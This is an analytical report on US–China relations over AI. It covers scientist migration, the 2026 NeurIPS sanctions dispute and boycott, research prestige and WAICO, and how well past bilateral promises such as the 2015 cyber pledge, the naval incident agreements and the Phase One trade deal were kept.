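Departures rose over the same years. The figures below, from Kim, cover scientists of Chinese descent in all fields. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Left the US | Share who moved to China | Number who moved to China |
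|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 900 | 48% | About 430 |
| 2015 | About 1,400 | About 55% | About 770 |
| 2021 | 2,621 | 67% | About 1,760 |

After the China Initiative began, departures accelerated by 75%. This is good evidence that the initiative pushed some people out, but not that it caused the whole rise, because departures had already grown by more than half between 2010 and 2015. Moves to China roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021, while moves to all other countries did not quite double, so China's own attractions must explain part of the change. Among Chinese graduate students in the United States who planned to go home, 41% gave family as their main reason, more than cited discrimination or economic prospects. Many are only children with ageing parents, a circumstance that American policy would not change.

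AI researchers seem to have been less likely to leave, since 87 of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in America. The China Initiative's lasting harm to the dialogue may be that it made those who stayed more cautious.

### The arguments for openness and for security

Simon argues for openness mainly in terms of American interests. The best evidence for this argument is that most Chinese scientists who train in America stay for years, including those who finished their doctorates as the China Initiative was starting. The United States therefore gets much of the benefit of training them. But Chinese enrolment has fallen 29%, from a peak of 372,000 in 2019 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, the total implied by the brief's figures by subject.

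The brief also argues that joint research lets Americans see what Chinese scientists are working on, and that ending it pushes the work into closed laboratories. This argument bears more directly on the AI talks, since a government that knows less about its rival may fear it more. But the brief gives no example from AI, and DeepSeek has kept publishing papers despite tighter controls on both sides.

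Supporters of tighter research security can point to Ding's conviction, which shows that one employee can take valuable AI secrets, and to *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the House committee on China. The report identified about 1,400 papers with both Pentagon funding and Chinese partners, and said that more than half of the papers involved organisations linked to China's defence industry. The papers were public, so they don't prove theft, but they do show that American military money supported work with people the Pentagon might one day face as adversaries.

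Frontier AI strengthens the security case for controls on researchers' movement, since testing a model for dangerous abilities can reveal secrets. Securing files may also be unable to protect the most sensitive knowledge. Lee worries that researchers who leave take tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking.

The two cases conflict less than they appear to. Simon accepts tighter controls on military uses of AI but wants officials to screen projects and people by risk instead of excluding a nationality. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, likewise want AI companies to vet staff by risk so that they can keep recruiting abroad. A week before the Anthropic order, a White House memorandum had listed personnel vetting among the things agencies could help AI companies with. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a Chinese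 passport should count as a risk in itself. Vetting suits cases like Ding's better than a nationality ban, because it can cover his outside work and unusual copying, and a ban would miss an American who sold the same files.

### Students and scientists in the summit texts

Scientific exchange was part of US–China summits long before AI was. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the two countries' science and technology agreement in January 1979, during Deng's visit to Washington. In December 2024, four weeks after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the governments renewed it for five years. According to Kwan, the new version covers only basic sciences such as meteorology and geology, and leaves out AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. The main agreement on scientific cooperation therefore does not help AI researchers.

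Student exchanges have fared better than researchers' movement. Both governments' accounts of the 2023 Woodside meeting supported more educational and student exchanges, and Xi invited 50,000 young Americans to China over five years. The invitation has since grown to 100,000. In Beijing in November 2026, an American delegate thanked China for it and said such exchanges build trust, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026). They may build trust among young people in general, but a study tour won't bring many AI researchers into each other's laboratories. In the AI passages of the September 2026 texts, the presidents agreed only to a dialogue and an incident channel.

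Meeting organisers such as the Safe AI Forum and Brookings could supply some of the missing evidence. They know whom they invited before and after China tightened its travel rules, who came and what reasons the others gave. If attendance fell among company researchers but not professors, and only at meetings outside China, the exit controls would be the likely cause. Showing that the lower attendance hurt the official talks would also require knowing who briefed each delegation.

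The presidents could run a more direct test by promising visas and exit permission to a short list of researchers, vetted by both sides, for one AI safety meeting. This would require few resources and reveal few secrets. If officials refused because someone on the list might spy or not come home, that would be evidence that the contest over talent limits the dialogue.

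## Research prestige: a reason to cooperate or to compete

Both governments want the world to see their country as a leader in AI, and both treat conference papers, popular models and big international meetings as proof. This desire for recognition could help the dialogue, because a country that wants respect has a reason to behave responsibly, but it could also hurt, because the most obvious way for either country to look like a leader is to be ahead of the other.

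### How a country earns standing in AI

Researchers earn prestige mostly through papers that selective conferences accept and other researchers cite. NeurIPS (2025) received 21,575 submissions and chose only 87 for talks. Several places can claim credit for a famous paper. 凤凰网 reports that the paper introducing ResNet, a way of building very deep neural networks, is the most cited research paper of this century by Nature's count. Kaiming He, a Tsinghua graduate, wrote it with colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and he now works for MIT and Google DeepMind.

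Companies earn standing when people use their models. Chinese developers have done well with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American officials prefer to count total use. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, describing the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware". In other words, he wants as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and hardware.

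Governments value research prestige partly for practical reasons, since a strong reputation helps a country attract students, customers and support for its rules. They also want status for its own sake. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko's *Status Seekers* (2010) applies ideas from social psychology to China and Russia. In their account, a state can adopt the leading countries' practices to join their club, try to beat them at what they do best, or try to excel in a different field. Its choice depends partly on whether the club seems open to newcomers. China has tried all three in AI: its scientists publish at American conferences, its companies compete with American ones on models, and its government has founded an international organisation.

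Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) found that countries with less international standing than their material strength would predict were more likely to start military disputes. Renshon estimated each country's standing from which others sent diplomats to it. Before the First World War, for example, Germany built a battle fleet partly to win British recognition, which led to an arms race. This evidence isn't about AI, but Chinese commentary on AI does contain grievances about standing. According to Asia Times, a Global Times commentary in July 2026 promised that China would earn "the standing it deserves" in setting AI's norms.

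Whether prestige helps the talks depends largely on whether the two governments care more about being first in AI or about being known as responsible, which both can achieve.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published its handbook for submissions to that year's conference. In it, the American foundation that runs the event wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to organisations under US sanctions, and linked to a government search tool covering several lists. According to Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026), these included the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, so the clause would have excluded researchers at Huawei and Tencent. US law restricts business with these companies, but Wired found no rule against publishing their research.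 Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously refused papers only from "Specially Designated Nationals", a narrower list that the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional body for computer scientists, responded on 25 March by asking all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it, according to Guangming Daily. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless the organisers corrected the rule. Many Chinese universities consult that list when they hire and promote, so removal could make a NeurIPS paper count for much less in a young researcher's career. The next day, the Chinese Association of Automation said it would delete NeurIPS from its own list without first giving the organisers a chance to correct the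 rule, according to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*.

On 27 March the government-affiliated China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped taking applications to fund travel to the conference. Under CAST's *Statement* (2026), papers accepted there in 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements when scientists applied for its projects. However, CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese scholarly society had evaluated it.

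Wired reported that at least six scholars publicly declined invitations to be area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewers. Some of the objectors had no link to China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to referee papers despite having no tie to a listed institution. The American neuroscientist Anthony Zador said the policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive", according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Others suggested that the foundation leave American jurisdiction.

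The organisers at first defended the clause as a legal requirement, but withdrew it on 27 March, soon after CAST's statement. In an apology on its website, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to much broader restrictions than it had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The revised clause, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, again covers only Specially Designated Nationals and people affiliated with them. It also wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, which makes confusion over sanctions law a more plausible explanation. The rule may well have been a mistake, but the boycott is probably why it lasted only four days.

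After the correction, the conference remained closed to some Chinese organisations. The narrower list includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to Tang (2026) in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

NeurIPS could deny Huawei's engineers a credential that employers recognise worldwide. Chinese scientists could withhold their papers from NeurIPS, which would greatly weaken its claim to represent the field. They could also refuse to review for the conference, which relied on 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025. Suppose people in China wrote two-fifths of the submissions and did two-fifths of the reviewing. If they all withdrew, the conference would shrink, but the remaining reviewers would each have the same number of papers to review. If they kept submitting but refused to review, everyone else's load would rise by two-thirds. The CCF asked for a full withdrawal,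 which would have hurt the conference's standing more than its operations.

CAST kept its penalty after the apology, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The penalty hurt Chinese scientists, and CAST had already got the rule corrected. Keeping the penalty therefore suggests that CAST wanted Chinese science to depend less on American conferences. CAST and other national bodies had also asked organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those events could become more competitive. However, keeping the penalty after the rule was corrected gives foreign organisers less reason to back down in a future dispute.

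Researchers may only partly follow these bodies' lead. After the CCF downgraded IJCAI, an AI conference, Chinese researchers still sent it more papers in 2026 than those of any other country, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, though visa problems then kept many of them from attending. But a former area chair told The Wire China that many peers would skip NeurIPS in case submitting looked "politically incorrect" and damaged their careers. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December, and a count of its papers by authors' workplaces should show how many Chinese researchers stayed away.

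The dispute probably accelerated a separation that had already begun. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that US–China partnership in AI research peaked in 2019. In Larson and Shevchenko's terms, the club looked closed for four days, and some Chinese institutions started putting more effort into their own clubs.

### How people use the rankings

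The Economist counted 2,152 NeurIPS 2025 first authors working in China and 1,810 in the United States. The first author is usually the person who did most of the work. The count sorts authors by where they work, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that reprinted The Economist's chart. A Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore counts for the United States. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) also found that China had become the largest contributor.

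In July 2026 the chart spread widely on Chinese social media, alongside an older Paulson Institute chart of where top researchers took their first degrees. Many readers concluded that China had overtaken the United States in AI as a whole. The business site Huxiu published a commentary replying that the trend was real but the conclusion didn't follow, since the count covers first authors at one conference and doesn't measure chips, capital or products. Even so, in November 凤凰网 ran a headline claiming that the strongest papers all came from China, above an article that discussed one such paper, ResNet.

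Others used similar figures for different purposes. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* presented them as a sign of British decline. Damien Ma, who led Carnegie's talent count, argued in the Washington Post that the United States should lift its restrictions on Chinese graduate students. People can use a ranking that favors one country to argue that the other should be more open, or equally that it should keep rivals out.

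Which country looks stronger also depends on what is counted. At ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, institutions in mainland China accounted for 43.7% of papers and American ones for 31.9%, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. But among the papers chosen for talks, the American share was about 40% and the Chinese share 30%. An American paper was therefore nearly twice as likely as a Chinese one to be chosen for a talk.

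La Nación reported a projection by The Economist that researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the past decade's trend continued. China's best-known evidence of leadership comes from a conference that an American foundation runs. A lasting boycott of that conference would lower China's ranking and upset the projection, even if Chinese scientists remained just as able.

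### Shanghai's claim to host the world

China made a larger claim to leadership in July 2026, when Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. According to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), the four-day event drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations and 11 winners of the Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. The city's vice-mayor called it China's "first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector", quoted in the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

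Moonshot released Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference and said it would be the world's largest open model. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that Xi called in his speech for "a symphony of global cooperation" and objected to "overstretching" national security. China often makes this complaint about American controls.

The day before the opening, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed* lists China among the 29, so the 28 partnerships that Chinese commentators celebrated are almost certainly with the other founders. These include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no member of the G7. WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance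 body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres endorsed it as a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023.

Xi's offers to developing countries committed China to fairly little. He promised 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. These offers are useful, and they are a plausible signal that China wants followers. They don't show whether it would accept limits on its own AI, because a government that meant to race would be just as willing to make them. WAICO could become a more credible signal if its members gained a right to examine Chinese models, but its published aims don't require that.

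The United States has mostly declined to compete in founding global institutions. Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that the administration prefers to shape norms through technical superiority, although it sees some value in coordinating with other countries on harms. The administration also helps countries pay for American technology. MeriTalk's *Trump administration ties AI exports, standards, financing to new global strategies* describes new lending programmes and $200 million for AI smartphones in the Indo-Pacific.

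The closest American equivalent to WAICO is Pax Silica, a group for securing AI supply chains that the United States launched with six partners in December 2025 and that now has 25 signatories. George Chen told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. That can't be the whole explanation, because Premier Li Qiang presented the idea for WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed. He did so at the 2025 Shanghai conference, where he warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

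After WAICO was founded, the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI. The draft warns them against "duplicative initiatives" and adds that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", but it does not name China or WAICO. The department had not sent the letter when The Next Web published *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

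The United States and China can still agree despite their rival groups. On 2 September, innovation ministers from the G20, which the United States chairs this year, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO, but China, which had founded WAICO without the United States seven weeks earlier, joined the consensus.

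### Ceremony at the summits

Business Today reported that the guests at the White House dinner for Xi in September included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The guest list displayed American strength and gave the executives access to a leader whose market several of them want. It was not evidence of restraint, since a president determined to win the AI race would have been equally glad to show off these executives.

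Honours such as the airport greeting Xi gave Trump in Shenzhen are useful to Xi because they please Trump without conceding anything on chips or Taiwan. Xi gained standing from the same visit. He hosted the first summit of the Chinese, American and Russian presidents, which Trump had pushed for, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. This could hurt the talks, because both men can go home with enough prestige to call the meeting a success and feel less need for a result on AI.

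The name "super intelligence" did Xi no harm, because China kept using its own term. If China had used the American term in its official texts, Xi would have shown some deference to Trump in front of his own party. Even then, the choice would have signaled something about the relationship, not about how China develops AI.

The dialogue itself is a better candidate for a costly signal. Trump agreed to talk to China as the other leading AI power, which gave China recognition that many Republicans would rather withhold. This hurt him politically at home, but it also gave him a summit result to announce, so it is hard to say whether he was worse off overall.

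### Applause for restraint or for speed

China's currency policy during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 supports the hopeful view of prestige. China refused to devalue the yuan while its neighbours' currencies collapsed, and foreign governments praised it as a responsible power. The decision made Chinese exports less competitive, so China gave something up for its reputation, although it also had its own reasons to want stability. Xi's talk of "responsibility" and human control of AI appeals to a similar audience.

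So far, though, people mostly judge success in AI by speed and size. They rank countries by papers, models by parameters and companies by users, and a laboratory that cancels a dangerous model does not rise in any of these rankings. 鉅亨網's article on the ICLR results praises Chinese researchers for concentrating on technical targets while their Silicon Valley counterparts are caught up in "philosophical" debates such as AI safety. American officials who measure success in tokens have no obvious reason to admire restraint either.

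In the game of racing and restraint, a government had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Prestige from other countries could change that threshold a great deal. Suppose first place brings one extra point of prestige, so that racing alone is worth 4 instead of 3. Restraint then never beats racing, and equals it only if the government is certain that its rival will hold back. Now suppose that racing alone is still worth 3, but other countries give a point to any government that holds back, whatever its rival does. The confidence it needs falls to one-third. If they give the point only when both hold back, it falls only to one-half, so praise helps most when it also goes to a government that holds back while its rival races.

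On the present evidence, prestige gives both governments a reason to hold talks and a stronger reason to keep racing between meetings. That evidence comes from cases in which looking responsible required very little sacrifice, and a case that required a large one would be far more informative. Suppose a Chinese company finished a record-breaking open-weight model, found that it could help amateurs make a virus, and kept it private. If People's Daily praised the company and the Shanghai conference gave it the main stage, that would show that restraint brings prestige, whereas quiet questions from officials about the release date would show that racing does.

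Promotion rules are a more ordinary test, and outsiders can check them every year. Chinese universities and American companies could give as much credit to a researcher who finds a serious danger in a model as to one who sets a record with it. Conduct in private matters too, because a government that behaves well only for its reputation has little reason to do so in confidential talks.

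## Which summit promises were kept

A promise costs a president little on the day of a summit, when both governments want something to announce. It costs more later, when an importer finds cheaper soybeans in Brazil or a new president arrives with other plans. Since 1998 the United States and China have made several promises that anyone can now compare with what happened afterwards, and a few of them came with numbers. Four tests help with the comparison:

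1. Is the promise precise enough for honest officials in both countries to agree on what would break it?
2. Can the other government see a breach?
3. Does a named office have to carry the promise out?
4. Did the promise survive a crisis or a change of leader?

Unlike the other tests, survival is a result. If those tests are useful, promises that are precise, easy to check and assigned to someone should survive more often than promises that aren't. An agreement can also stay in force for years after one side has stopped doing what it promised, so survival doesn't mean the promise was kept.

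### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions against Chinese companies and officials linked to the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's state visit to Washington that September, so China sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the party's most senior officials, to negotiate, as Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat*. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of trade secrets to help its companies compete, though both remained free to spy for national security.

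To carry out the pledge, the White House named the secretary of homeland security and the attorney general as the American chairs of a new dialogue on cybercrime, and China agreed to appoint an official of ministerial rank. The two sides were to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that.

Hacking did fall. FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) found that these groups broke into 262 networks, 182 of them American, between early 2013 and mid-2016. The number of active break-ins dropped from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The Cipher Brief puts the number at just over 30 in early 2015 and around two dozen when the presidents made the pledge.

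Most of the fall therefore came too early for the pledge to explain it. If the last figure was eight, the count fell by 52, and 36 of that drop, or about 70%, came before the announcement. The summit could have had some effect in advance, since FireEye noticed a further dip before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. Even if the visit explains the whole fall after early 2015, that is only about 22 of the 52.

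The earlier decline began in mid-2014, soon after the United States indicted five Chinese officers for hacking, but its cause is still disputed. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, credited American pressure as a whole, which he compared in MIT Technology Review to "a giant 'No trespassing' sign". An article in Lawfare gives more weight to Xi's reforms, which centralised military hacking and cracked down on officers who used state resources for private gain. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, adds that the army probably moved its hackers from commercial to military work. Segal and Laskai raise the possibility that China handed commercial spying to more skilled hackers in its Ministry of State Security. FireEye's data can't rule this out, because the company could count only the break-ins it found.

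The pledge's wording made breaches hard to prove. One group entered an American technology company's network in August 2015, a month before the pledge, and was still collecting data on navigation software the following March. China had probably broken its word if the files went to an airliner manufacturer, but not if they went to a missile designer, and an American victim would rarely find out who received them.

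In November 2017 the Justice Department indicted three employees of a Chinese cybersecurity firm for hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. The US trade representative concluded in 2018 that China was still breaking into companies' networks to take their secrets, Asia Times reported. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was violating the pledge, though he also told Reuters, the South China Morning Post's source, that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015.

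Segal and Laskai suggest that China either never meant to stop hacking and wanted only to avoid getting caught, or no longer saw a reason to comply once Trump imposed tariffs and investment limits. The 2017 case slightly favours the first explanation because prosecutors dated that hacking to before the big tariffs of 2018. However, they did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. The ministers' dialogue met three times under Obama, and its successor under Trump met once, in October 2017.

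### The Incidents at Sea agreement

The usual model for a lasting agreement between rival powers is the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their ships sometimes bumped each other, and pilots made threatening passes over the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

National Defense University's *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* attributes the Soviet change of mind mainly to fear that an accident would spread. More than 200 Soviet vessels took part in a single exercise in 1970, so a collision could easily draw in nearby ships. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that the admirals worried about inexperienced young captains operating far from home. Soviet ships had also begun to watch American forces around the world, much as American ships watched theirs. Each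 navy could now harass the ships watching it, and both wanted to continue their surveillance safely.

The resulting rules are concrete. A captain may not simulate an attack on the other navy's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance, and a pilot may not perform aerobatics over ships, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both the captain and the other ship's crew can tell whether he has broken these rules. Complaints go through the naval attachés in each capital, and the two navies meet every year to review what happened.

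A summit helped to produce the agreement. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the first round of talks took place in October 1971, in the same week that the governments announced Nixon's trip to Moscow. Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, remembered thinking that they now had a deal, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

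The Incidents at Sea agreement faced its hardest early test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the US Navy's chief considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that a delay would let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the Harlan County. The Americans attended but declined the lavish outings, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

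The reviews continued through the worst years of the early 1980s. Winkler records only one long delay in that decade, in 1985, when the defence secretary moved the meeting from May to November after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". In return, the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

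Secrecy made such exchanges easier. The American naval staff stamped the meeting papers for American and Soviet eyes only. At one review, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him, which would have been much harder to say in front of journalists. The Soviet navy also had a selfish reason to protect the meetings. No other branch of the Soviet military had such contact with its American counterpart, and this gave the admirals prestige when they competed for money at home.

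The agreement did less than its admirers claim. Incidents had dropped sharply in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement existed, and then risen again. The rules covered only the high seas. An Air University review of Winkler's book on the subject describes how Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea in 1988, in waters where the governments disagreed about the right of passage. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* argues that the agreement only changed the form of the rivalry.

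It has nevertheless outlived the Soviet Union. The American and Russian navies held a review in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that high-level military communication between the two countries stopped later that year, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that they agreed to restore it only in February 2026.

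### The 1998 maritime agreement with China

American and Chinese defence officials borrowed much of the 1972 text for their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which they signed on 19 January 1998. The agreement set up annual talks on safety at sea and in the air. In 2014 and 2015 the two ministries added detailed rules for encounters, including one against aiming guns or fire-control radar at each other's ships.

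These talks have been much easier to interrupt. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The working group had last met by video in December 2021. It next met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, nearly 28 months later, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) announced. Keeping this earlier summit promise had required a new one, which Biden and Xi made at Woodside when they agreed to resume military talks.

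By about the time the talks resumed, the Pentagon had documented more than 180 coercive or risky incidents, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. The break in talks probably did not cause most of these incidents, because a government that wanted American aircraft away from its coast had reason both to fly close to those aircraft and to refuse to discuss it.

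David Winkler, the historian who described the Harlan County episode, thinks the rank of the signatories matters. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, he writes that Warner and Gorshkov signed for their heads of government, whereas the agreement with China is only between defence ministries. Chinese leaders can therefore order their ministry to break off contact. That may be part of the reason, but an American defence secretary could postpone the Soviet talks too.

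The National Defense University study has a more convincing explanation. Most dangerous encounters happen near China, where American ships and aircraft gather intelligence. American officers see this as lawful routine, while Chinese officers see it as a threat and want it to end. One Chinese officer told his American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety "but we care about national security more". Greater danger suits the Chinese side up to a point because it might persuade the Americans to leave, and safety rules are hard to enforce when one side uses the risk on purpose.

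The two sides also air their complaints more openly than the Cold War navies did. After the November 2025 meeting, the Chinese navy publicly criticised American patrols, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. In its statement after the May 2026 session, the navy again objected to American reconnaissance, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

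Since 2024, though, the talks have been held twice a year, and they continued after Trump returned to office. Officers met in April 2025, while the trade war was escalating. They met most recently in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit, and settled topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. The resumed talks have not yet been tested by a crisis over Taiwan like the one in 2022.

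### Soybeans, aircraft and Phase One

The Phase One trade deal was more specific than either maritime agreement. Trump and China's vice premier, Liu He, signed it in January 2020, after Trump and Xi had agreed to a truce at two G20 summits. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the 2017 rate, for a total of about $502 billion. Trade officials had to meet regularly, and the United States could restore tariffs if China fell short.

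China bought far less from the US than it promised in Trump's trade deal. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, tracked the purchases month by month in *China Bought None of the Extra $200 Billion of US Exports in Trump's Trade Deal* (2022). He found that China bought about 58% of the promised total, or roughly $290 billion. If it had matched its 2017 purchases in each of the two years, it would have bought about $302 billion. Farm goods came closest to their target, at 83%.

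The pandemic began within weeks of the deal's signing and ruined the market for travel, which counts as a service export. Boeing could not deliver its best-selling jet for much of the period because regulators had grounded it. These events excuse some of the shortfall, but the purchase targets had looked implausibly high even before the pandemic. Customs data showed that China was missing them, yet the United States did not open a formal investigation until October 2025, after Biden had left office and nearly four years after the targets expired.

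China's newer promises vary in how easily anyone can check them. At Busan in 2025, it agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. According to the Heritage Foundation, it promised in Beijing in May 2026 to buy at least $17 billion a year of other farm goods over the same years, and 200 Boeing aircraft. The soybean promise is set by weight, so price changes don't affect it, but a price rise would help China reach $17 billion while buying less of the other goods. The published aircraft pledge has no delivery date, so China could go years without clearly breaking it.

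By November 2026 China was on track with its soybean purchases but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised, Head Topics reported. State trading companies handle much of China's soybean buying from America, so the government can meet that target with a few instructions. Beef and fruit purchases depend on many more private importers. China may also be holding back purchases as a bargaining tool, as the former Chinese official Shen Weizhong described. The annual figures, due early in 2027, will show whether China bought the rest late or not at all.

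### Geneva and Lima

The promise of more AI talks after Geneva was vague. When Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two sides would hold a second round of the AI dialogue and a call between military theatre commanders "at an appropriate time". The commanders spoke within two weeks, but the AI officials never met again under Biden. The AI dialogue was harder to arrange than the call because the governments had to agree on its purpose.

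They had not agreed on that in Geneva. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) saw a better chance in 2026 because Chinese institutions had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, had tested models for extreme dangers, and a co-founder of Anthropic called its results similar to his own company's.

The renewed dialogue also started later than Bessent had forecast. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The New York session took place 18 weeks after the summit. China had not confirmed Bessent's timetable, so the delay did not break a promise.

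The Lima statement on nuclear weapons has lasted longer, in that neither government has publicly withdrawn it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* says the two governments agreed on more in it than they had on any other shared problem in 15 years. That overlooks their cooperation on climate change, which helped produce the Paris agreement of 2015. No office exists to carry out the statement, and outsiders can't see whether a Chinese or American general has let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

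R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing, because it could not verify compliance the way navies once did by counting warship tonnage. This objection is strong against a limit on how powerful models may become, but weaker against the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, because neither president has much to gain from giving up that control. For the same reason, the statement's survival is weak evidence that an AI limit would last.

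Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed extending the statement to other nuclear powers and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so officials would have to decide which uses are acceptable. Such a detailed promise would be easier to break, and keeping it would be more significant.

### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

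Both governments have also joined some wider declarations on AI and declined to join others. The British government started this series of declarations at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met in Woodside.

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
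| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, a week after its officials had discussed AI risks with the Americans in Geneva. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China did not rule out joining later and signed the declaration at the Paris summit. By then Trump had returned to office, and his administration refused to sign. A year later the US signed the New Delhi declaration, at the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration was not binding. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines.

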